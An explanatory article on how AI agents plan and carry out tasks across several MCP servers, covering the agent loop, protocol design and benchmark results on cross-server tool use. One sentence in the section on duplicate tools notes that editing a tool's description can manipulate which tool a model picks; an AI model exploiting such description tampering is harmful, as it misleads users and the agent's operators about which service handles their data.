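# Cross-server orchestration by AI agents: planning across independent services and how it fails

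## What cross-server orchestration is

In cross-server orchestration, an AI agent carries out one task using tools from several independent services. No service has the whole plan, so the agent has to work out which tools to use and in what order, and pass each result to the step that needs it.

*Effective Patterns for Advanced MCP Usage* (Jones and Antanavicius, 2026, republished by O'Reilly) describes a real case in which an agent files an expense claim using two services, neither of which could do it alone. The agent finds a shop's order confirmation in a Gmail inbox and extracts the attached receipt. It then logs in to a benefits provider with a one-time code sent to the same inbox, uploads the receipt and submits the claim.

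In an invented example, a company wants to renew its contract with a customer, Marlow Printing. The agent reads Marlow's record in the customer database, creates an invoice in the billing system, books a call in the calendar, and sends an email that quotes the invoice number and the time of the call.

### The agent loop

An *agent* here is a language model that calls tools in a loop and reads the results until it judges the task done. The model only produces text. A *tool call* is a structured request in that text to run one named function with stated arguments, and ordinary software around the model runs the function.

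*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from its instructions, the definitions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model returns a tool call, the software runs the function, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call. At one call per round, the renewal takes five rounds, four for the calls and one for the closing message to the user.

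The model can therefore use only the information about the invoice that is in its prompt. The prompt has a maximum length, called the *context window*. When a Codex conversation passes a set threshold, the software replaces it with a shorter version, so an invoice number from an early call stays usable only if the shorter version includes it. The closing message is also model output, and a message such as "The contract is renewed" ends the loop whether or not the email was sent.

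### How MCP joins the agent to the services

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) announced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI assistants to the systems that hold people's data. Before MCP, every new data source needed its own custom connection. The current version is dated 2026-07-28. Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) give March 30, 2027 as the target date for the next version in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*.

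Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles. The *host* is the application that runs the model and connects it to the servers. A *server* is a program that offers a set of tools over MCP. A *client* is a component that the host creates to talk to exactly one server. The *service* is the system behind a server, such as the billing system, with its own data, accounts and rules. For the renewal, one host runs four clients, and the host alone handles the user's consent and gathers the results from all four.

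A client finds out what a server offers by sending it a request named `tools/list`. Each tool in the reply has a name, usually a description in plain language, and an *input schema*, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool accepts. The billing server might list this:

```json
{
  "name": "create_invoice",
  "description": "Create an invoice for one billing account and return its number.",
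  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "account_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "due_date": { "type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD" }
    },
    "required": ["account_id", "amount", "due_date"]
  }
}
```

The host places the definition in the model's prompt, along with those of the other three servers' tools and any built-in host tools. Suppose the model generates a call to `create_invoice` with account `MP-88`, amount 4800 and a due date in January. The billing client sends the call to its server in a `tools/call` request. The server checks the arguments, creates the invoice and returns a short text, "Created invoice INV-2291", and perhaps the same data in structured form. The host appends the result to the prompt, and the loop repeats.

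Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error for failed calls. If the due date is in the past, the server returns an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation, which the client should pass to the model so it can correct the date and retry. A request for a tool that doesn't exist produces a protocol error, which models are less likely to recover from.

Schemas can catch many errors. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Improving Tool-Call Reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* describes a demonstration bank tool whose schema requires an approval code for any transfer above $10,000, so a validator can reject a call without the code before the bank's ledger changes. But a schema covers only the arguments of one call to one server. The billing server's schema cannot check 4800 against the price in Marlow's customer record, so a well-formed invoice for the wrong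 amount passes.

### Where the outputs meet

MCP's design principles keep servers apart. A server receives only the information it needs and cannot read the whole conversation or see inside other servers. The calendar server, for example, receives the arguments of the booking request but nothing about the invoice. If the agent then has to write an email that quotes the invoice number and the time of the call, the model's context is usually the only place that contains both.

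The 2026-07-28 version goes further in this direction by removing sessions, which let a server relate one request to the ones before it (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Each request must contain everything the server needs to process it (Model Context Protocol, *Overview*, 2026). A shop server that needs to remember a basket now returns an identifier, say `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model must repeat it in every later call about that basket. The maintainers report that this works better than hidden session state, because the model can see the identifier and pass it between tools (Model Context Protocol Blog, 2026).

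So the model carries identifiers even when it works with a single server, and working with several is less different than it first looks. The difference is that, with several servers, the one that receives an identifier may not be able to check it. The shop server issued the basket identifier, so it can reject one that is wrong or has expired. The mail server has no record of invoices, so if the model writes `INV-2219` instead of `INV-2291`, the server sends the email with the wrong invoice number.

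An older option ran against this isolation by letting a server that asked the host's model to generate text also ask for context from all connected servers. The current version still contains the option but deprecates it, and new software should not use it.

One service's output usually reaches another through the model's context, but it can also bypass it. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of an agent that copies the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting from one service to another. The agent may process an extra 50,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads) because the transcript passes through the model twice. To avoid this, the agent can write a short program that calls the tools and passes the data between them. *Exploring File Uploads and Downloads in MCP*, by Delimarsky and St. Charles (2026), describes a draft extension that sends a file straight to its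 destination without the model handling the contents. As of November 2026, the extension had no reference implementation. Services can also have their own links to other systems or people. Many billing systems email invoices to customers without an agent's help, and MCP does not govern what happens behind a server.

### The shape of the renewal

A *dependency* is a relation in which one call needs the output or the effect of an earlier one. The renewal has five that rest on data:

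- The invoice needs the billing account and the price from the customer record.
- The booking needs the contact's address from the customer record.
- The email needs that address too, plus the invoice number from the billing system and the time from the calendar.

Drawn as a diagram, this forms a diamond, with the record at the top, the invoice and the booking side by side in the middle, and the email at the bottom. Another line runs directly from the record to the email. No line connects the invoice to the booking, so the agent can make those two calls in either order or at the same time.

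The line from the booking to the email is also a dependency on an effect. Once the agent has chosen Tuesday at ten, it has everything it needs to write the email, even though the calendar hasn't confirmed the booking. If it sends the email then and the booking fails, the customer has an invitation to a call that isn't scheduled.

None of the four servers has this diagram. The listing for a `send_email` tool would include fields for a recipient, a subject and a body, but it wouldn't show that part of the body must come from a billing system. The agent has to infer the dependencies from the user's request and the tool descriptions.

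### The definition and its neighbours

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Bench*, use the term "cross-server orchestration" for part of what they test, on 28 live servers with 250 tools between them. They write a tool call as a triple:

⟨server, tool name, parameters⟩

The server has to be included because MCP tool names should be unique within a server but can repeat across servers. Two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, and the host has to tell them apart, for example with a prefix. Wang and colleagues treat the whole task as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. The state is everything true in the world of the task, which for the renewal includes the contents of all four services. The agent never sees that state directly, so it chooses each round's calls based on the outputs of its earlier calls.

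A *cross-server plan* is a plan for one task whose calls go to two or more servers. In cross-server orchestration, an agent makes such a plan, carries it out while moving data between servers, and revises it as results come in.

A fixed automation workflow can make the same four calls. A programmer would write a script that runs a month before each contract expires, reads the record, puts the price in an invoice, takes the first free slot and adds both values to an email template. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows from agents by what directs the steps. Code written in advance directs a workflow, even if some steps use a language model, while in an agent the model directs its own process. Suppose Marlow's record contains the note "do not invoice until we send a purchase order number". The script would bill them anyway unless its programmer had foreseen such notes.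 An agent can read the note and stop, though it can also misread a harmless note and stop unnecessarily. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks because they are predictable, and warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. For a company that renews thousands of identical contracts, the script is probably the better choice.

"Orchestration" can also mean coordinating several models. In what Anthropic calls the orchestrator-workers pattern, a central model splits a task into parts, delegates them to other models and combines their results. Cross-server orchestration means coordinating work across several services, however many models are involved. Either can occur without the other, since one agent can run the renewal across four servers and five agents can divide up a search of a single database. When they occur together, with one worker handling billing and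 another handling mail, for example, the invoice number has to be passed from one model's context to the other's, a step that a single agent doesn't need.

### Two hard cases

The renewal is awkward because its services are independent of one another. The number of servers is only a proxy for that independence. Each service has its own *state*, so creating an invoice changes nothing in the calendar. Each sets its own permissions for the agent, and MCP's authorisation rules tie a client's *credentials* to the issuer that granted them. The services use different *names* for the same customer, so Marlow is a record number in the customer database, `MP-88` in billing and an email address in the calendar. They also *fail* independently, so the mail server can be down while billing works. Because each client talks to one server, no single MCP request can make the invoice and the email succeed or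 fail together.

A gateway is a single server that sits in front of several others, such as those for a company's mail, chat and code hosting. Envoy AI Gateway's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Gateway* documents software of this kind, which merges the tools of several servers into one interface. A gateway changes little about the services behind it, even though the agent now sees only one server. A plan that reads an email, opens an issue in the code host and posts in the chat is therefore no longer cross-server if we count the servers the agent sees. Deleting the email still does not retract the chat message, and the chat service can still fail by itself. The gateway can prevent clashes between tool names, but a colleague still has a different identifier in each of the three services. Credentials also stay separate. When an agent requests the list of tools, Envoy AI Gateway forwards the request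 to every server behind it and sends each one only the credentials configured for that server.

The gateway removes repeated setup. Jones and Antanavicius describe an aggregator that gives each user one endpoint and one login per service, where seven applications and six servers would otherwise need 42 separate connections. This is convenient for the people who configure the system, but the agent's plan has the same dependencies and can fail in the same ways, so it still counts as a cross-server plan even though the agent connects to only one endpoint.

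The second case is the opposite of the first. Suppose the customer database has two servers, one for editing records and one for running reports, and both read and write the same tables. If an agent corrects Marlow's address through the first and then fetches a report through the second, its plan is cross-server by the number of servers it calls. But a record number refers to the same record on both servers, and the correction shows up in the report without the agent carrying it there (assuming the report server keeps no stale copy). If the database goes down, both servers fail at once. The agent is therefore working within one service as far as state, naming and most kinds of failure are concerned.

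Two servers that share a database can still be partly independent. The report server may accept only a read-only credential, so an agent that sees an error through it may be unable to fix the error there. The two servers would also normally save their changes separately, so an edit through one may take effect while an edit through the other fails. Counting servers therefore does not show how independent they are, or in what respects.

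## Is planning across servers harder than planning within one?

In most tests, agents score lower on tasks that span several servers than on tasks that stay within one. But multi-server tasks also tend to need more calls and may give the agent more tools to choose from, so the lower scores don't show that crossing between services causes the trouble. A useful comparison for the Marlow renewal is the same job in an imagined business system where one server covers customers, invoices, meetings and mail.

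### The argument for extra difficulty

Planning across several servers usually means choosing from more tools. If each of the four services lists 20 tools, the model reads 80 definitions to find the four it needs, and some of the other 76 may look just as suitable.

Plans also get longer across servers. The vendor of an all-in-one system could write one `renew_contract` tool that creates the invoice, books the call and sends the email. Nobody has written that tool for four unrelated products, so the agent makes at least four calls, and a fifth if it has to look up which billing account belongs to Marlow.

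The services share no schema either. Four services can have four different keys for Marlow and four ways of writing a date, where a single system would have one of each. The agent has to match them up, and often no server can catch a mistake.

The services also fail independently. If four services are each up 99% of the time and their outages are unrelated, all four are up together only about 96% of the time (0.99⁴).

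All of this is plausible, but only the missing schema and the independent failures are specific to crossing services. A single server can list dozens of tools, and a plan within one service can require dozens of calls. If agents do worse on cross-server tasks only because those tasks are longer, they should do just as badly on single-server tasks of the same length.

### How errors compound

The usual argument about length is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose each call succeeds with probability *p*, a plan needs *n* calls, and all of them must succeed. If errors are independent of one another, then

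P(plan succeeds) = *p*ⁿ

If each call succeeds with probability *p* = 0.95, a plan of four calls succeeds 81% of the time and a plan of eight calls 66% of the time. The longer plan fails more often only because it has more calls.

The exact probability that all *n* calls succeed is the product of *n* probabilities, each the chance that one call succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. The formula *p*ⁿ applies when these probabilities are all equal, but for real agents they usually aren't.

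One reason is that an agent can repair failed calls. When the billing server rejects a due date, for example, the agent can read the error and try again. If it repairs a share *r* of its failed calls, the success rate per call rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. Repairing half of them raises 0.95 to 0.975, and eight calls then succeed 82% of the time, about as often as four calls without repair. But repair isn't automatic. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), a study of long agent tasks, found that agents retried the same failed tool after about 47% of errors, and about as often in runs that failed as in runs that succeeded. It also found that straying from the usual set of tools did somewhat more harm in short tasks than in long ones, perhaps because long tasks leave more chances to recover.

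Errors also cluster, which leaves more plans free of errors for a given average accuracy per call. If the agent opens the wrong Marlow's record, the invoice, the booking and the email will all be wrong. Errors cluster, too, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the agent gets every call right in half of all tasks and 90% of calls right in the other half. Its average accuracy is still 95%, but it completes 72% of eight-call plans instead of 66%.

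*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong this clustering can be. It tested 24 models on 750 tasks built from 121 live servers, and counted a task as solved only if all three attempts succeeded. The best model, Qwen3.7-max, succeeded in 58.9% of single attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the model would have solved about 20% of tasks, but it solved 51.2%. It therefore reliably solved about half the tasks and mostly failed the rest, so its average success rate describes few of them well. The benchmark measured repeated attempts at a task rather than successive calls within one, but an average success rate per call can mislead in the same way.

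Longer plans fail more often. Across the 24 models, the share of tasks solved was 39% for chains of one or two tools, 23% for three or four, and 13% for five or more. This decline is less steep than *p*ⁿ predicts. If short chains average 1.5 tools and medium ones 3.5, compounding from 39% would give about 11% for medium chains, half the observed 23%.

Even *n* depends on the design of the tools. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares agents that write shell scripts with agents that send one request to a service at a time. A script can update dozens of records in a loop and still count as a single call, while an agent sending individual requests needs a separate call for each record. The formula is therefore best used to show why a plan's length matters. It can't forecast how often a particular agent will finish a particular plan.

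### MCP-Bench: the same score, worse choices

The MCP-Bench results from 2025 allow a direct comparison. Wang and colleagues tested 20 models on 56 single-server tasks, 30 two-server tasks and 18 three-server tasks. In one multi-server task, a user wants a week of hiking and camping that starts and ends in Denver, so the agent has to combine maps, weather forecasts and national park data.

Every task, single-server or multi-server, also came with ten *distractor servers*, which the task didn't need and which added more than 100 tools. The number of tools therefore can't explain much of the difference between the two settings.

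Their formal model of a task, a partially observable Markov decision process, is a tuple:

(*S*, *A*, *O*, *T*, *R*, *U*, Σ)

*S* is the set of possible states, *A* the agent's actions, *O* what it can observe, *U* the possible instructions and Σ the set of servers. *T* maps a state and an action to a new state and an observation, and *R* gives each state a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's tools are all the servers' tools pooled into one set, and the server is only a label on each call. Moving `create_invoice` to a different server without changing what it does would change only the label. So in this model, any difficulty in planning across servers has to come from how the tools behave or what the agent can see of the results, not from crossing servers in itself.

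The overall score runs from 0 to 1. It combines automatic checks, such as whether the arguments fit the schema, with grades from a *judge model*, here OpenAI's o4-mini. GPT-5 scored 0.749 on single-server tasks and 0.750 on multi-server tasks. Weaker models mostly scored lower on multi-server tasks. Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 0.590 to 0.520, and Amazon's Nova Micro from 0.520 to 0.493 (the figure in the paper's results table; its text gives 0.471). Of the 20 models, 18 scored lower with several servers.

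The judge's separate grades are more informative than the totals. Averaged over the 20 models, they come out as follows:

| What the judge graded | Single-server | Multi-server | Models that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task fulfilment | 0.455 | 0.462 | 7 of 20 |
| Grounding in tool results | 0.579 | 0.554 | 18 of 20 |
| Tool appropriateness | 0.655 | 0.570 | 20 of 20 |
| Parameter accuracy | 0.622 | 0.533 | 20 of 20 |
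| Dependency awareness | 0.444 | 0.427 | 15 of 20 |
| Parallelism and efficiency | 0.276 | 0.265 | 14 of 20 |

Every model chose less suitable tools and filled in their arguments less accurately when a task involved several servers instead of one. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to dependency awareness and parallelism, but the grades for those two skills changed much less. The agents also fulfilled the tasks about as well as they did with one server. One explanation is that they took more detours but still reached similar results, since 19 of the 20 models made more calls on the multi-server tasks. OpenAI's o3, for example, went from 23.0 calls per task to 33.7.

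GPT-5's figures also show how badly *p*ⁿ can mislead. It averaged 76.5 calls on single-server tasks, with 99.5% free of errors, and 81.9 calls on multi-server tasks, with 98.7% free of errors. If errors were independent and one failed call ruined a task, its share of successful runs would have halved, from 68% to 34%, but its score didn't change. Presumably, many of those calls were repeats or unnecessary lookups.

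The share of calls that ran without an error fell for all 20 models, by between 0.1 points (o3) and 7.7 points (Llama 3.3 70B). The drop fits the premise about independent failures, but models passing bad arguments in their calls could explain it equally well, and the figures don't separate the two causes.

The grades warrant caution for two reasons. Three people who checked the judge's grading on a separate set of tasks gave it an average agreement score of 1.43 out of 2. The single-server and multi-server tasks also differ, so the multi-server ones may have been harder or easier for reasons unrelated to servers.

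### ETOM: chains within and across servers

In *ETOM*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gap. They collected 491 servers with 2,375 tools from a public registry and wrote tasks at five levels. The last column gives GPT-4.1's scores with ToolShed, a retrieval system that searches all the tools as one flat list and shows the model the best candidates.

| Level | What the agent must do | Tasks | Average steps | Average servers | Score |
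|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the tool for a direct command | 781 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 69.9 (exact match) |
| 2 | Find a tool when several might serve | 773 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49.0 (exact match) |
| 3 | Chain tools within one server | 327 | 2.87 | 1.00 | 82.6 (F1) |
| 4 | Chain tools across servers | 103 | 3.83 | 3.78 | 55.1 (F1) |
| 5 | Turn down a request no tool can meet | 91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 81.3 (exact match) |

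With so many tools, several can often do the same job, and a scorer that accepts only one of them would mark good plans as wrong. Dong and colleagues therefore built *equal function sets*, groups of tools that count as interchangeable. They searched for tools with similar descriptions, had a language model judge each pair, and joined the matching pairs into 145 candidate groups. They then tested the groups against actual requests and had human reviewers settle the borderline cases, which left 95 sets. For example, Notion's and HackMD's tools for listing notes have nearly the same description, but the reviewers separated them because Notion's tool can't find a document stored in HackMD.

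*F1* is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the agent's chosen tools that are right and *R* is the share of the right tools that the agent chose. Suppose an agent plans the Marlow renewal correctly but leaves out the calendar booking. Then *P* is 100%, *R* is 75%, and F1 is about 86%, even though the call hasn't been booked.

GPT-4.1's score fell from 82.6% within one server to 55.1% across servers. The plans also grew from an average of 2.87 steps to 3.83, so length could account for part of the drop. As a rough estimate, if each step is equally likely to succeed and a plan succeeds only when every step does, a score of 82.6% over 2.87 steps implies a success rate of about 93.5% per step. At that rate, plans of 3.83 steps would score about 77%, so the added length would explain about 5 of the 27.5 points.

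F1 isn't a probability, so this calculation has no firm basis. If every step had the same chance of being right, the average share of right tools wouldn't fall as chains got longer, and length would explain none of the gap. Dong and colleagues' results for a small model, Qwen3-4B, with ToolShed allow another estimate. Within one server, its F1 fell from 70.2 on two-step tasks to 43.1 on seven-step tasks, or about 5.4 points per extra step. The same model scored 69.4 at level 3 and 37.5 at level 4. One extra step would account for about 5 points of that 32-point drop, much the same share as before.

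So most of the gap in ETOM comes from something other than length. Dong and colleagues tested 17 combinations of a model and a retrieval system, and all of them scored lower at level 4 than at level 3.

The most likely explanation is that the right tools are harder to find across servers. Level 4 tasks use almost as many servers as steps. The renewal, for example, takes four calls to four services. In a chain within one server, finding the right server narrows every later step to a handful of tools. Across servers, the agent has to search all 491 again for nearly every step. Showing the model more candidates doesn't solve this. With Llama 3 8B, the gap between the two levels was about 25 points whether ToolShed retrieved one candidate or 20.

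MCP-Zero, another retrieval system, first picks likely servers and then searches for tools inside them. It ran much faster than ToolShed, but GPT-4.1 scored even lower with it, at 53.1 on chains within a server and 34.2 on chains across servers. If MCP-Zero picks the wrong server, the right tool never appears among the candidates.

Dong and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call *contextual drift*. In failed runs, they saw agents lose earlier results or the user's constraints as they moved between servers, then choose tools that were less and less relevant to the request. In the renewal, an agent might read in the customer record that Marlow wants calls only in the morning, create the invoice, and then book the call for the afternoon.

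This failure is plausible, but ETOM is weak evidence that server boundaries cause it. Dong and colleagues don't report how often it happened. ETOM also never ran the tools. In one of its setups, a successful call returned only the chosen tool's name, server and input schema, so the agent never received an invoice number that it could lose. The version of MCP-Zero they tested also splits a request into parts and searches for each part separately, which could drop a constraint even when all the tools are on one server.

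ETOM and MCP-Bench tested models from 2025, and many of ETOM's were small even then. The leading models have since reached roughly 80% on *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test built around cross-server tasks, so a current model might show a much smaller gap than the ones these benchmarks measured.

### MCP-AgentBench: separating servers from calls

Guo, Xu and colleagues came closer to holding length fixed in *MCP-AgentBench* (2025). They wrote 600 requests for 33 servers with 188 tools. They sorted the requests by whether they involve one server or several, and by whether they take a single call, independent calls in parallel, or dependent calls in sequence. Each of the six combinations has 100 requests. A judge model marked each final answer as a pass or a fail.

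They tested ten models with ReAct, a prompting method in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions. They also tested seven of the ten with the model's built-in format for tool calls, which makes 17 pairings. Averaged over those pairings, the pass rates were:

| Calls needed | One server | Several servers | Pairings that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 61.8% | 57.1% | 9 of 17 |
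| Parallel | 53.3% | 35.8% | 17 of 17 |
| Sequential | 49.4% | 38.3% | 12 of 17 |

The single-call row is the best match for length, since every request in it needs exactly one call. But one call can't cross servers, so "several servers" here means only that the agent must choose the right server from several. Having more servers to choose from lowered the average score only slightly. Much of that drop came from one pairing, Qwen3-235B with built-in tool calls, which often made no call at all and fell from 68% to 20%. Without that pairing, the average drop is about 2 points.

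Claude 4 Sonnet's score on single calls in its built-in format rose from 61% to 74% with more servers. Guo and colleagues explain that it tended to answer simpler requests from memory, which counted as a failure, while harder requests led it to use the tools. So part of the difference between one server and several reflects how readily a model calls tools at all.

In the other two rows, parallel tasks lost 17.5 points, even though they don't require agents to carry results from one server to the next. Sequential tasks, where each call depends on an earlier one, lost only 11.1. This suggests that agents struggled more to cover every part of a request that spans several fields than to pass data along. This evidence is weak, because the categories don't fix how many calls a parallel or sequential task needs, and with 100 requests per cell, a single model's pass rate is uncertain by about 10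 points either way.

Guo and colleagues also left out every server that keeps state between requests, because they are hard to reset between runs. That rules out anything like a billing system, where an invoice remains after the agent creates it.

### Tests from 2026

The newer tests suggest something similar. In DynamicMCPBench, Kamiński and colleagues found that agents called the right tool on the wrong server in only 0.2% of runs. Agents instead had trouble finding tools and finishing the work.

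The same study also separated the effect of a long tool list from the effect of missing tools. On 150 of the tasks, the model MiniMax-M3 passed 44% when given about eight tools, including all those it needed. It passed 36% when given the full catalogue of 1,168 tools, and 24% when a retrieval system picked eight tools for it, because those eight included every necessary tool in only 48% of the tasks. Both problems can arise within one large server, but missing tools are probably more likely when a plan needs tools from several unrelated services.

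In two of the hardest kinds of task in DynamicMCPBench, an agent must either choose among servers that offer a tool of the same name or feed one tool's output into another. The 24 models solved about 14% of these tasks, compared with about 40% of tasks that tested whether they would confuse a single tool with a similar one. But the harder tasks also required several steps, so they don't isolate the effect of working across servers.

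*MyPCBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a personal computer, where the separate services are applications. The six models averaged 61.0 on contained actions, 47.8 on tasks that compare information from several sources, and 38.1 on tasks that coordinate many steps. But the strongest model, a version of Claude Opus, did about as well on coordinating steps (76.6) as on comparing sources (76.1).

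Some of the difficulty has little to do with servers. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks within one personal application, such as Slack or Instagram, and across several. They report that agents explored too little of what the tools could do and missed information that was in the user's accounts but not in the request. An agent could miss Marlow's note about purchase order numbers in the same way, even though the note is in the first record it reads.

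### What crossing adds

Much of the difficulty comes from the length of the task, and that part would remain even if one server offered every tool. Spreading the work over several servers does seem to add some difficulty, mostly because agents have more trouble finding the right tools and giving them the right arguments. In MCP-Bench, all 20 models showed this effect, but GPT-5's two grades each fell by only about 0.03, compared with an average of about 0.09. The effect probably shrinks as models improve.

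There is much less evidence on the other two premises, because the tests mostly leave out what makes services independent. ETOM simulated its tools, and MCP-AgentBench avoided servers with state. In DynamicMCPBench, 88% of the tasks only read data, and the agents received recorded replies, so no service could go down mid-run. None of these tests would show what happens when the billing system has created an invoice and the calendar then rejects the booking. If planning across servers adds difficulty beyond choosing tools, it is most likely to arise in cases like this.

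Kamiński and colleagues labelled each of their 1,845 tasks with the length of its chain and whether it spans servers, as 528 do. Their paper breaks down the results by length and by category, but doesn't compare single-server and cross-server tasks of equal length. They released the result of every run, so anyone could make that comparison, which may give a cleaner measure of the difficulty that selection adds.

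## Choosing among tools that overlap

Independent developers write MCP servers without checking what other servers already offer, so an agent connected to several of them often has tools that overlap. The overlap causes three separate problems, which need different remedies. In the Marlow renewal, they might look like this:

- In a *name collision*, two servers give different tools the same name. The customer database and the mail server both offer `search`, so a call to `search` is ambiguous.
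- *Duplicate tools* do the same job. If the company connects two servers to the same mailbox, the agent can send Marlow's email through either.
- *Look-alike tools* seem to do the same job but reach different data. The agent can search for Marlow's discount in the customer database or in the sales team's notes, but only the notes contain it.

### Name collisions and duplicates

Ordinary software can handle name collisions without the model's judgement. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* gives two examples. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, prefixes each tool's name with a unique identifier, while OpenAI's library for building agents stops with an error when two names clash. Kamiński and colleagues found in DynamicMCPBench that agents seldom mix up servers in this way.

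In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) extracted 1.3 million tools from the source code of public servers and sorted them into 58,915 groups by function. They found that 98.5% of tools had at least one alternative in the same group, and 74.1% had at least 20. For example, 18 tools from different servers send an email through Gmail. The grouping is imperfect, since only 85% of the pairs they checked within a group were comparable.

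Duplicate tools may differ in ways that their definitions don't show. In 60% of the groups that Tang and colleagues compared, some of the projects behind the tools were recently active and others weren't. A model that sees only names, descriptions and schemas may also choose for poor reasons, a weakness that an attacker can exploit. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) cites earlier findings that models favour some tools over equivalent ones, and that editing a tool's description can raise its use more than tenfold.

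Duplicate tools can also become look-alikes without any change to their code, because their results depend on which account they use. Suppose one Gmail server is logged in to the sales mailbox and another to a manager's personal account. Their tool definitions may be identical, but only one server can find the message with Marlow's purchase order number.

### The campaign data in Notion

The first version of *MCP-Atlas* describes a run that failed because some tools looked alike. A user asked for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on ad controls. The user also wanted the start date and locality of the company's own campaign with the highest engagement rate, among those that began between 2015 and 2023. The agent needed three of its 15 tools, one to search for papers and two to search and query Notion, an app for teams' notes and databases. The other 12 were distractors, including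 two from a memory server, which stores facts as a graph of linked entries.

The agent found the abstract. It then searched the memory server for the campaign, found nothing, and read the whole graph, which covered only a construction company and its staff. It stopped looking, told the user it couldn't find any campaign data, and suggested checking the advertising database directly. The data was in Notion, where three campaigns tied for first place with an engagement rate of 15%.

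Trying the memory server first was reasonable, because nothing in the tools' names shows which server has advertising data. The agent's mistake was to treat an empty result from one server as if it covered all of them. The list of tools was short and every tool's name began with its server's name, so neither the number of tools nor a name collision can explain the failure.

*MCP-Atlas* classes the run as a tool-usage error. Such errors accounted for an average of 57% of each model's failed tasks, but 36 of those 57 percentage points came from runs in which the model called no tool at all, so the figure doesn't show how often models fail because they confuse similar tools.

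### Tool-space interference

Microsoft researchers use the term *tool-space interference* for cases where tools that work well separately make an agent less effective when they are available together. The agent may take more steps, use more tokens, recover poorly from errors, or fail the task.

Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which several agents work together, already has a web browser and a command line. If a developer adds the MCP server for GitHub, a site that hosts code, the system has three ways to work on a code repository and has to choose among them at every step. It can also lose track of which branch (a separate line of work on the code) each tool is using and whether each is logged in. Switching branches in the browser doesn't switch the branch at the command line, and permission to use the MCP server doesn't log the browser in. If the system changes tools partway through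 a task, it could edit the wrong branch.

Microsoft offers this as an illustration and doesn't measure how often interference happens. It did count some of the conditions that could lead to it. In 2025, its researchers launched servers from two public registries and kept 1,470 after removing those that were empty, broken or redundant. A program listed each server's tools and used GPT-4.1 to plan test calls to them. The results were:

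- Name collisions involved 775 tools. The most common shared name was `search`, on 32 servers, followed by `get_user` and `execute_query`, on 11 each.
- Most servers had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256 and the next ten had more than 100 each. GitHub's had 91.
- The program got successful results from 1,312 tools, and the median output was 98 tokens. One tool averaged 557,766 tokens, more than GPT-5's entire context window of 400,000.

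A typical server is therefore small, and four of them might give the renewal agent only 16 tools. But one huge server can crowd the tool list for all the others, and one oversized result can fill the context before the agent reaches the next service. The output sizes may not be typical of business systems, because many popular servers require a login and the program couldn't test those fully.

### Listing every tool or searching for a few

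The simplest way to present tools is to list them all in the prompt, as the host does in the renewal, and let the model choose. This leaves no tool out, but the definitions take up space in every round. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a deployment at PayPal where the definitions used 140,200 tokens, or 70% of a 200,000-token context window, before the user had asked for anything. They would fill only 14% of a million-token window, but the model would still have to find the right few among more than 1,700 tools.

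The alternative is *tool retrieval*, or tool search, which shows the model only a few candidates. It usually works like this:

1. Before any request arrives, software converts each tool's description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The agent writes a query that describes the tool it needs.
3. The software converts the query in the same way and ranks the tools by how similar their embeddings are to it.
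4. The host adds the top few definitions to the prompt.
5. The agent calls one of those tools or tries another query.

Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LiveMCPBench*, rank tools with a formula that uses the descriptions of both the server and the tool:

score = (*s*_server × *s*_tool) × max(*s*_server, *s*_tool)

Each *s* is the similarity between the query and one description. Suppose the renewal agent searches for a tool to "send an email about an invoice". The mail server's `send_email` might have similarities of 0.8 for the server and 0.6 for the tool, which gives a score of 0.384. The billing system's `email_invoice` might have 0.5 for the server and 0.9 for the tool, which gives 0.405. The billing tool ranks first, even though it sends a standard message that can't include the time of the call. The agent can still pick the right tool if the search returns five, but if it returns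 only one, the agent never sees `send_email`.

Retrieval can also fail because of the query. Mo and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a summary of the day's news saved as a PDF. An agent may search for one tool that does both, when the catalogue has separate tools for news and PDFs. In another example, the query is sensible but the ranking fails. The agent searches for a way to convert a YouTube video to MP3, and the search misses a suitable downloader because the tool's description mentions "extract audio tracks" instead.

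If the host lists every tool, the model may overlook the right one or run out of space in its context window. The right tool may be missing if the host retrieves only a few, and the model can't easily tell whether the search missed it or the catalogue doesn't have it. Neither method shows what data a service contains, so retrieval wouldn't necessarily have led the *MCP-Atlas* agent to Notion.

### LiveMCPBench and MCPVerse

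LiveMCPBench tests how well agents retrieve the tools they need. Mo and colleagues collected 70 servers with 527 tools and wrote 95 everyday tasks, such as analysing a spreadsheet or looking for travel tickets. Each search returned five tools. A judge model decided whether the agent had completed the task, and it agreed with human reviewers about 80% of the time.

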